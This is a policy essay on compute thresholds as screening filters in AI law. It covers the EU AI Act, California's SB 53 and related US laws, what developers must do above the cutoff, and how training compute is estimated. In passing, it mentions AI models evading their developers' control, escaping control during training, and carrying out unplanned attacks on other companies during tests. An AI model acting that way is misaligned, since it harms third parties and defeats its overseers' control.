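# Compute thresholds as screening filters for AI regulation

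## Training compute and the objection that thresholds are arbitrary

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an AI developer takes on extra legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments turned to these thresholds in 2023, when they wanted closer oversight of the most powerful general-purpose models (such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks) and needed a way to identify them in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets it at 10^26, the same figure as President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

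Critics have called compute thresholds arbitrary from the start. The usual defence is that they work like a medical screening test, used to select models for examination, and that what happens to a model depends on the results of that examination.

### What training compute counts

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this is multiplying and adding. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, compares it to typing numbers into a calculator trillions of times. One such calculation, say 0.5 times 3.2, is a floating-point operation, or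 FLOP. The standard definition, given in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which computers store with a movable decimal point.

A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the paper on which most of the defence of thresholds as screening filters rests, gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so running one at that speed for a week gives a total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Two chips running for half a week give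 the same total.

People sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. The ABC News story gives the American cutoff as 10^26 operations "per second", while Murphy Institute's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, which reposts the opening of the same story, correctly gives it as a total. Performing 10^26 operations per second would take about 320 billion A100 chips. The revoked executive order did contain a per-second figure, but it applied to computing clusters, regardless of how their owners used them.

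The cutoffs differ by large factors, even though their exponents are close. The same executive order set the smallest one below, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The times are calculated from the A100's top speed, and real training runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout.

| Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 | One A100 | 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
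| 10^23 FLOP | 1 | about 10 years | about 9 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 | about 1,000 years | about 5 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | about 10,000 years | about a year |

Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs roughly $7 million and a 10^26 run $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used rounder figures of $10 million and $100 million. He thought that very few American companies had then spent $100 million on one run but that many had spent $10 million, so he expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned for. The gap between the thresholds also matters less over time. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace at which it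 increases tenfold in about 20 months.

The word "training" is ambiguous. Developers first put a model through a long main run, called pre-training, and then through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). The EU counts both. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total in 2024. Neither counts inference, the computation a finished model uses to respond to each request.

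### The objection

Under the AI Act, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible harm on a large scale, unless its developer can show otherwise, while a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 does not. It is hard to imagine a test that could tell the two apart. A model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as compute grows, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes that fall as relatively smooth, with no step that would suggest where to set a threshold. Particular abilities do sometimes seem to appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, were very poor at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. But other abilities appeared at other amounts of compute, so these jumps don't give a reason to set the threshold at 10^25 either.

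The thresholds are also round numbers, which suggests that they are arbitrary. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the fullest version of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She found no policy that justified 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. The American and European figures came within a year of each other but differ by a factor of ten. There is some evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but Hooker notes that both effects appear far below either threshold. If governments have other, future harms in mind, she wants them to say which. She also doubts that more careful thought would produce a better number. Regulators would have too many models to handle if the threshold were too low, and the rule would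 have no practical effect if it were too high. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a given threshold is too low or too high.

Another objection is that compute does not measure harm. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz put it crudely, according to ABC News, when he asked, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" A large training run can produce a harmless model, and a small one can produce a model that outperforms older, larger ones. Hooker's examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters, though parameters measure size rather than training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds a problem that has grown since Hooker wrote, which is that a model trained below the cutoff may perform like one trained above it if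 given enough computation at the time of use. Governor Gavin Newsom of California also objected to relying on compute when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 cutoff, in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him as contrasting regulation based on cost and number of computations with evaluation of a system's actual risks.

Calling a compute threshold arbitrary can mean several things, and some of these objections are stronger than others. A threshold could always have been set slightly higher or lower, but this is true of every line on a continuous scale, including voting ages and speed limits, and few people want to abolish those. The objection is much more serious if training compute has little to do with the law's purpose, or if lawmakers cannot place the threshold even to within a factor of ten.

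The level of the threshold is still disputed. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks allows that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier. He objects to where the threshold is set, which is a narrower objection than Hooker's to defining it in FLOP at all.

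### The reply: an initial filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, concede much of this. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is, in their words, "a very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on factors that can't be measured from the model itself, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with attacks and accidents.

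Heim and Koessler draw a different conclusion from this crudeness. Regulators have to trade off how easily something can be measured against how closely it tracks risk. Heim and Koessler propose matching the burden of a requirement to the quality of the measure that triggers it, so a crude measure is enough for light, provisional requirements but not for burdensome, final ones. They therefore argue that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that selects models for oversight and further scrutiny. The results of that scrutiny, above all of capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do in hazardous fields such as cyberattack or biology), should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They allow some precautions at the filter stage, such as protecting the model against theft, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out not to need them.

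A compute threshold helps governments identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and it makes the companies developing them spend money on finding out whether they could. It also exempts other developers. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, defended its cutoff as a way to exclude models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Transformer argues that measuring danger directly, as some critics propose, would require expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such risk. The startups those critics want to protect would then have to pay for the evaluations.

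Other regulators use thresholds this way with little controversy. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigates further only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must assess the systemic risks it creates once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform dangerous. Heim and Koessler would use rules without a compute threshold for problems that do not depend on the size of a training run, such as biased hiring software and copyright infringement.

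Treating the threshold as a filter answers Newsom's question fairly well, since a regulator can count computations first and evaluate actual risks afterwards. It answers Hooker less well, because lawmakers still have to justify a number. But they need to show only that a threshold of 10^25 sends a manageable number of models for examination and lets few dangerous ones past, not that danger begins there. Hooker would also keep some sort of threshold, but she recommends one that moves each year with the models released, together with an index of several measures in place of compute alone.

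### Screening and diagnosis

Doctors have long separated screening from diagnosis. They offer a cheap screening test to many people, most of them healthy, to decide whom to examine. They then make a diagnosis by examining those people to establish whether each one has the disease.

Bowel cancer screening is a familiar example. Health services in many countries post a kit to people above a certain age, who send back a stool sample for a laboratory to test for blood. Haemorrhoids can also cause bleeding, and some tumours do not bleed, so a result above the cutoff leads to a colonoscopy, not directly to surgery. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and takes tissue from anything that looks wrong, and treatment depends on what the doctor finds. The cutoff does not correspond to any particular change in the bowel, and countries set it at different levels, partly because they differ in how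 many colonoscopies they can provide.

A cancer screening cutoff can be useful even though risk doesn't jump at that point, and the same reasoning answers the objection that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is arbitrary because nothing changes there. But doctors can follow large groups of people, count who turns out to have cancer, and adjust the cutoff. Nobody has a similar record of AI models and large-scale harm to use in adjusting the compute threshold.

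### What the defence depends on

A compute threshold can serve as a screening test and still be a poor one. The defence of thresholds as screening tests depends on five claims, and refuting any one of them would substantially weaken it.

1. Crossing the cutoff triggers examination and little else. The more a developer must do merely because of the number, the better the number has to be. Heim and Koessler judged the AI Act "mostly" in line with their scheme, and their hesitation concerned its duties to reduce risk and secure the model, which could go beyond scrutiny.

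2. The number is available early, cheap to check and hard to dispute. Companies plan large runs carefully and can estimate the total before they start, and the firms that rent out the chips can confirm usage without seeing how the model works. Against that, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measurement existed when they wrote.

3. Compute tracks capability well enough to sort models. It need not predict what any one model can do. Heim and Koessler call this the most important of compute's useful features and perhaps the most controversial, and it is the one that better algorithms and heavier computation at the time of use threaten most.

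4. The errors are tolerable in both directions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that where the duty is only to register a model, a wrongly caught company loses some time to paperwork; rules that block a model's release would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The paperwork adds up, since, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) points out, any fixed cutoff catches more models every year. And none of this says anything about the dangerous model that slips underneath.

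5. Better tests follow. A stool kit would be of little use in a country without colonoscopies. If capability evaluations are unreliable, or if nobody acts on their results, the crude first number ends up doing the work that its defenders say it should never do.

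## What a model's developer must do after crossing the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds as screening tests start from the claim that, under the law, crossing the cutoff begins an examination of the model and does not declare it dangerous. This claim can be checked by looking at what each legal duty requires and what triggers it.

The duties fall into five kinds. Notification means telling a government or the public about a model. Evaluation means testing the model for dangerous abilities. Security precautions protect it against theft, mainly by guarding its weights (its parameters), which a thief would need to run a copy. Mitigation means changing the model, or restricting who can use it, to reduce a danger. A prohibition forbids training or releasing the model.

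A compute threshold used as a screening filter can reasonably trigger notification and evaluation, because these make up the examination that follows screening. Requiring security precautions is also easy to defend, at least for a while, because a thief who copies the weights before testing ends will keep them whatever the results. Requiring mitigation is consistent with using the threshold as a filter only if the test results determine how much mitigation the developer must do. A prohibition based on compute alone is inconsistent with that use.

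The table lists the duties of a developer above the cutoff under each of three laws. The column for SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, shows what companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must do.

| Kind of duty | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days |
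| Evaluation | None required | Test the model, including by simulated attack | Test the model as the company's own published framework provides |
| Security precaution | None required | Protect the model and the hardware that holds it | Follow the framework's security practices |
| Mitigation | None required | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Follow the framework, which ties mitigation to test results |
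| Prohibition | None | None from the number alone | None |

### The American laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required little of companies beyond reporting. According to Heim and Koessler, a company working on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about any training it was doing or planning, how it protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), along with the steps it took in response. The order did not require companies to protect the weights or do red-teaming. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. They approved of this pressure, provided companies could relax their security later if a model turned out not to need it.

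The order left little evidence of how such a filter works in practice. As of July 2024, there was no official report of any model above the general cutoff. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

California's law has lasted longer. Governor Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

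The lower tier carries light duties, none of which involves testing the model. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a short report covering details such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

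A start-up with revenue below the law's cutoff could raise the money for a 10^26 training run, which Heim and Koessler estimated would cost about $70 million in chip rental. The company would have to describe its model to the state but not examine it for danger. The revenue test is a second filter, and revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which is a reasonable aim. But the test makes the examination of a model that has crossed the compute threshold depend on its developer's revenue.

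Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities could pose such a risk, tests for them, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments". With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments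 and their results. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it has told the state of another reasonable schedule.

Heim and Koessler recommend this order, in which the company counts operations, then tests the model, and bases its mitigations on the results. SB 53 does not describe models above 10^26 operations as dangerous or treat those below the cutoff as safe. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require a new law.

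The weak point of California's SB 53 is the quality of the testing, because the company sets the capability thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them, and if it then followed its framework, it would be hard to say which part of the law it had broken. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

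New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Both states require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that Illinois's will begin in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, which should make it harder for the company to ignore its own framework, but does not independently assess whether the model is dangerous.

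By late 2026, these laws had produced little that outsiders could judge. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California as still making its first implementation choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which fits the idea of using thresholds to select models for examination. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027. New York's law takes effect that month, according to an April 2026 notice on the legal news site Mondaq, and large developers in Illinois must start filing disclosure statements then.

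### The European presumption

The screening defence is hard to apply to the AI Act because the Act requires more than a closer look at models above its threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must both look for that risk and reduce it.

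Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also add a model it judges equivalent, whatever the model's training compute.

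The Act therefore presumes that a model above the compute threshold is highly capable, which might turn out to be false. It then classifies any model that matches the most capable ones as having systemic risk. But a model can be among the most capable in the world without being dangerous. If the leading models one year were all harmless, they would still start out in this class.

Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The provider must also produce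 the technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content required of every provider of a general-purpose model, however little compute it used.

Most of these duties involve notification and evaluation, and the security duty is the kind of precaution that Heim and Koessler accept. The duty to "mitigate" risks, however, could conflict with using the threshold only as a screening filter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the Commission wants providers to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If every provider whose model passed 10^25 FLOP had to install a fixed set of safeguards against all of these harms, compute alone would determine the safeguards, whatever an evaluation of the model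 found.

The Act leaves the details to codes of practice, and Heim and Koessler argue that a code can and should make the required safeguards depend on the results of evaluations. The EU published a code for general-purpose models in July 2025. Providers may use it to show that they comply, and those who don't sign it must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, according to the copy of the Act on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page.

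Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives an example of mitigation. Anthropic, which has signed the EU's code of practice, limited its Claude Mythos model to selected and vetted partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU's guidance on mitigation suggests this kind of staged access. Anthropic was responding to what Mythos could do, and did not mention the size of the training run when it explained the decision. But it made the decision before the EU could enforce these duties, so the case shows that mitigation can follow evaluation, but not that the AI Act caused Anthropic to act.

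### The right to rebut

Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the presumption by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risks although it meets the condition. The burden of proof is on the provider, so if the arguments don't persuade the Commission, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class.

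Heim and Koessler consider it important that a provider whose model crosses the cutoff can stop further evaluations and drop its precautions if it evaluates the model and finds no systemic risk. A patient with a clear colonoscopy would likewise need no immediate follow-up.

The wording of Article 52 supports them only in part, because a provider must submit any arguments with its notification, within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the condition. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks may well pass before there is a finished model to test. An argument at that stage would have to rest on the design, the training data or the record of similar models. Article 52 allows reassessment, based on new reasons and after at least six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated by its own decision. It gives no express right to reassessment to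 a provider that learns only from testing the finished model that the model is harmless. The Commission could presumably still consider that evidence, and it would be odd if it refused.

It is unclear whether any provider has used Article 52(2), and a successful rebuttal might leave little public trace. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish providers' arguments or its reasons for accepting them. The best public clue might be a model that is missing from the list despite being widely believed to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

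Providers may also have commercial reasons not to contest the classification. The simplest way to show that a model has no dangerous abilities is to show that it isn't very capable, and few companies that have just spent millions on training would want that on file with a regulator. Outsiders can't tell whether the right to contest works in practice until they can see how the Commission treats a serious attempt to use it.

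### Whether the label is a verdict

*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article on a German digital-business site, reads the Act very differently from Heim and Koessler. It says the 10^25 threshold itself decides whether a model counts as a systemic risk, and so whether its developer takes on the resulting duties for testing, incident reporting and company governance. The article sees the jump in duties at that point as more a change of regime than a further step up a scale, and calls the threshold a political decision that the Commission presents as a technical parameter.

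The Act's wording encourages this reading. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) repeated the Commission's definition of these models as having such advanced computing capabilities that they "could" seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, or society as a whole. The label "with systemic risk" leaves out the "could". Even Heim and Koessler write that the Act "deems models as high-risk", in the caption to a diagram of the two routes into the class.

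A defender can reply that a legal presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and that this burden should fall on the provider, which knows far more about its model than the Commission does and can test it more cheaply. "Risk" is also a weaker word than "danger". A positive stool test does mean a higher risk of cancer, and a doctor who says so has not diagnosed cancer.

Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument about duties. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test and secure the model, and report on it. Crossing the threshold doesn't stop the provider from training or selling the model, and the code can base any heavier measures on the test results. The critics are closer to the truth about the label. A screening programme would call such a model "referred for evaluation" and change the description when the results came in. The Act instead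 classifies it as a model with "systemic risk", which is what the tests are meant to detect, and the label stays unless the provider persuades the Commission to remove it.

Crossing the threshold could also matter outside the AI Act. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat large training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, which can decide whether a company has to pay for an accident. An EU classification of the model as one "with systemic risk" would help a claimant even more, and the company might have to explain to the court that the label was based on the number of operations used in training.

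### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security reports that it can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. Before that, the EU's threshold had identified models that the Office had no reliable way to examine, so it relied heavily on developers' goodwill. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer for Mythos. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

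The office used its new powers for the first time on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one, the office asked about safety and security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, a duty that does not depend on the 10^25 cutoff. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and if the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

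In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had received requests for information. Both had admitted that their software carried out unplanned attacks on other companies during tests. The Commission can fine a provider with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, under a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

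This record covers only a few months, but the Commission began by asking questions, which fits an examination better than a verdict. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did say that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That would be a kind of prohibition, but it would be based on what the company had found out about its system rather than on the compute total.

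### The same two steps for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which Heim and Koessler cite as a precedent, already used a threshold in this way. A platform or search engine that reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU is classed as "very large", and the measures it must then take depend on what its own risk assessment finds. The act also requires outside audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares to the new audits of AI developers in Illinois.

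The case of X, formerly Twitter, shows how the steps fit together. X's number of users brought it under the stricter rules and the Commission's scrutiny, but did not by itself lead to a case against its Grok chatbot. Help Net Security recounts that the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

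Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has a looser version of the same rule. Organisations must assess the effects on privacy before they process personal data "on a large scale". The law left member states to define "large scale", and they chose different numbers, most of them based on how many people the data concerns.

The parallel with AI is good but incomplete. A platform's number of users is part of the harm it can do, because it limits how many people a bad design can reach. Training compute is less directly tied to harm, since a regulator has to infer a model's ability from compute and then its danger from ability. The two laws also name their classes differently. "Very large online platform" describes what the Commission counted, and California's "frontier model" roughly does the same. If the AI Act had called its class "very large models" and kept every duty the same, critics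 would find it much harder to say that the label amounts to a finding that a model is dangerous.

### Triggers and caps

A compute threshold can also serve as a cap. A law that forbade anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations might look like a stricter version of the AI Act, since it would use the same unit, but the screening defence would not support it. That defence accepts a crude threshold only because a better test follows. A cap prevents the model from being built, so there is nothing to test, and the regulator would never find out if the model would have been harmless.

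Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements counts against a ban on training, which is neither. They allow an exception where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. For example, they would require large providers of computing power to check who their customers are, based on the threshold alone. The exception is justified because the burden falls on a few companies able to carry it. A cap on training might also bind only a few developers, but it would burden everyone who would have used their models.

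A cap on training compute could still be defended on two grounds. One is that training is itself dangerous, because a model might escape its developer's control or be stolen before anyone has tested it. The other is that no available test can show that a model above a certain size is safe. But an advocate of a cap has to show that the danger above it is great enough to justify giving up every harmless model there. Setting a cap therefore requires a judgment about how dangerous the models above it are, which defenders of screening say a screening threshold never requires.

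Some rules fall between a trigger and a cap. A law might forbid training above 10^27 operations until a regulator has reviewed the developer's safety plan and its tests of smaller models. Such a rule is a trigger if the review takes place and can end in permission. If the regulator has no staff to do reviews, or if no evidence could satisfy it, the rule is in practice a cap.

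## Estimating and verifying training compute

Every duty described so far depends on a training compute figure that the developer calculates itself. Defenders of compute thresholds claim that the developer knows this figure before training starts, that others can check it easily, and that it leaves little room for dispute. The first claim is the strongest. Anyone who can see the developer's records can check the figure easily, but outsiders can only estimate it. The figure has also become easier to dispute since 2024, because developers now do more of their computing outside the main training run.

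### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

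Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. Anyone can make this estimate because Meta published both the parameter and token counts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, such as 40 billion out of 400 billion, entering the total overstates the compute about tenfold. The token count must also include repeats. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion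 training tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 at 40 percent utilisation performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under three days and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days. A developer that knows how many chips it has booked can therefore forecast when a run will cross a threshold, but the forecast depends on utilisation. The same cluster would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 at 30 percent utilisation, and about 23 days at 50 percent.

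The two methods can give somewhat different estimates for the same training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The formula based on parameters and tokens excludes this recalculation, while a measurement of how busy the chips were may include it. The Commission lets providers exclude the recalculation.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. They must record their assumptions and, when they notify the European Commission, give the total to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. With a 30 percent margin, a provider could honestly report 8.0 × 10^24 for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. A model with an estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

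Heim and Koessler did not think the exact estimation method mattered much, given how fast training runs were growing. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 30 percent error equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size is tolerable in a test that only selects models for examination.

### Knowing the total before training

A company has to budget for a large run in advance, and the EU's rules rely on this. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before it starts the main run, and to notify based on that estimate. California's SB 53 also relies on forecasts, since it covers a company as soon as it starts training. The company in the example above would therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of its run, four weeks before the count reached 10^26.

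Advance knowledge matters most for security, because a developer that expects to cross the threshold can protect its systems against theft before it has anything worth stealing. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to prefer compute to measures that require a finished model.

The forecast is less reliable for compute used after the main run. The European Commission treats all of the provider's later work on a model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle and adds its compute to the total. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring. For example, if a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the model crosses the EU threshold when customers are already using it. The company should foresee this when it plans the later training, but it may not have known when it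 began the main run.

### What goes into the total

The AI Act counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission turned this into a general rule to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and listed examples and exceptions.

| Use of computation | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes |
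| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating training data that the public can access | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
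| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Testing, including simulated attacks | No |

California's SB 53 also counts compute cumulatively, adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It provides less guidance than the Commission on everything else in the table.

The laws also differ on which operations to count. California counts both floating-point operations and operations on whole numbers, as the revoked executive order did, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler counted operations of every kind in case that changes. The Commission counts a low-precision floating-point operation the same as a precise one.

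#### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. First, fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pre-training. Second, researchers had measured how a model's performance improves with pre-training compute, so Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for a threshold that added other kinds. Third, they thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone fine-tuned a model, since many companies may fine-tune the same one. They knew of exceptions to the first reason, with fine-tuning reaching 14 percent of pre-training compute in the largest ordinary case they had found and about 200 percent for one small robotics model.

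Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument that later training is too small to matter. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. If later training adds 1 percent, the total is 6.06 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold on either count. If later training equals pre-training, the cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but the count that Heim and Koessler recommended is still well below it.

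A cumulative count of training compute is now the better choice for a filter, though Heim and Koessler's point about evidence still has some merit. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pre-training, so a cumulative total adds together unlike things. But leaving out half of the computation is worse, particularly when developers are using it because it makes their models more capable. Heim and Koessler also allowed that pre-training might become less decisive. Their objection about repeated measurement matters less if the law, as in the EU, makes each developer count only its own later training and has a separate rule for other companies.

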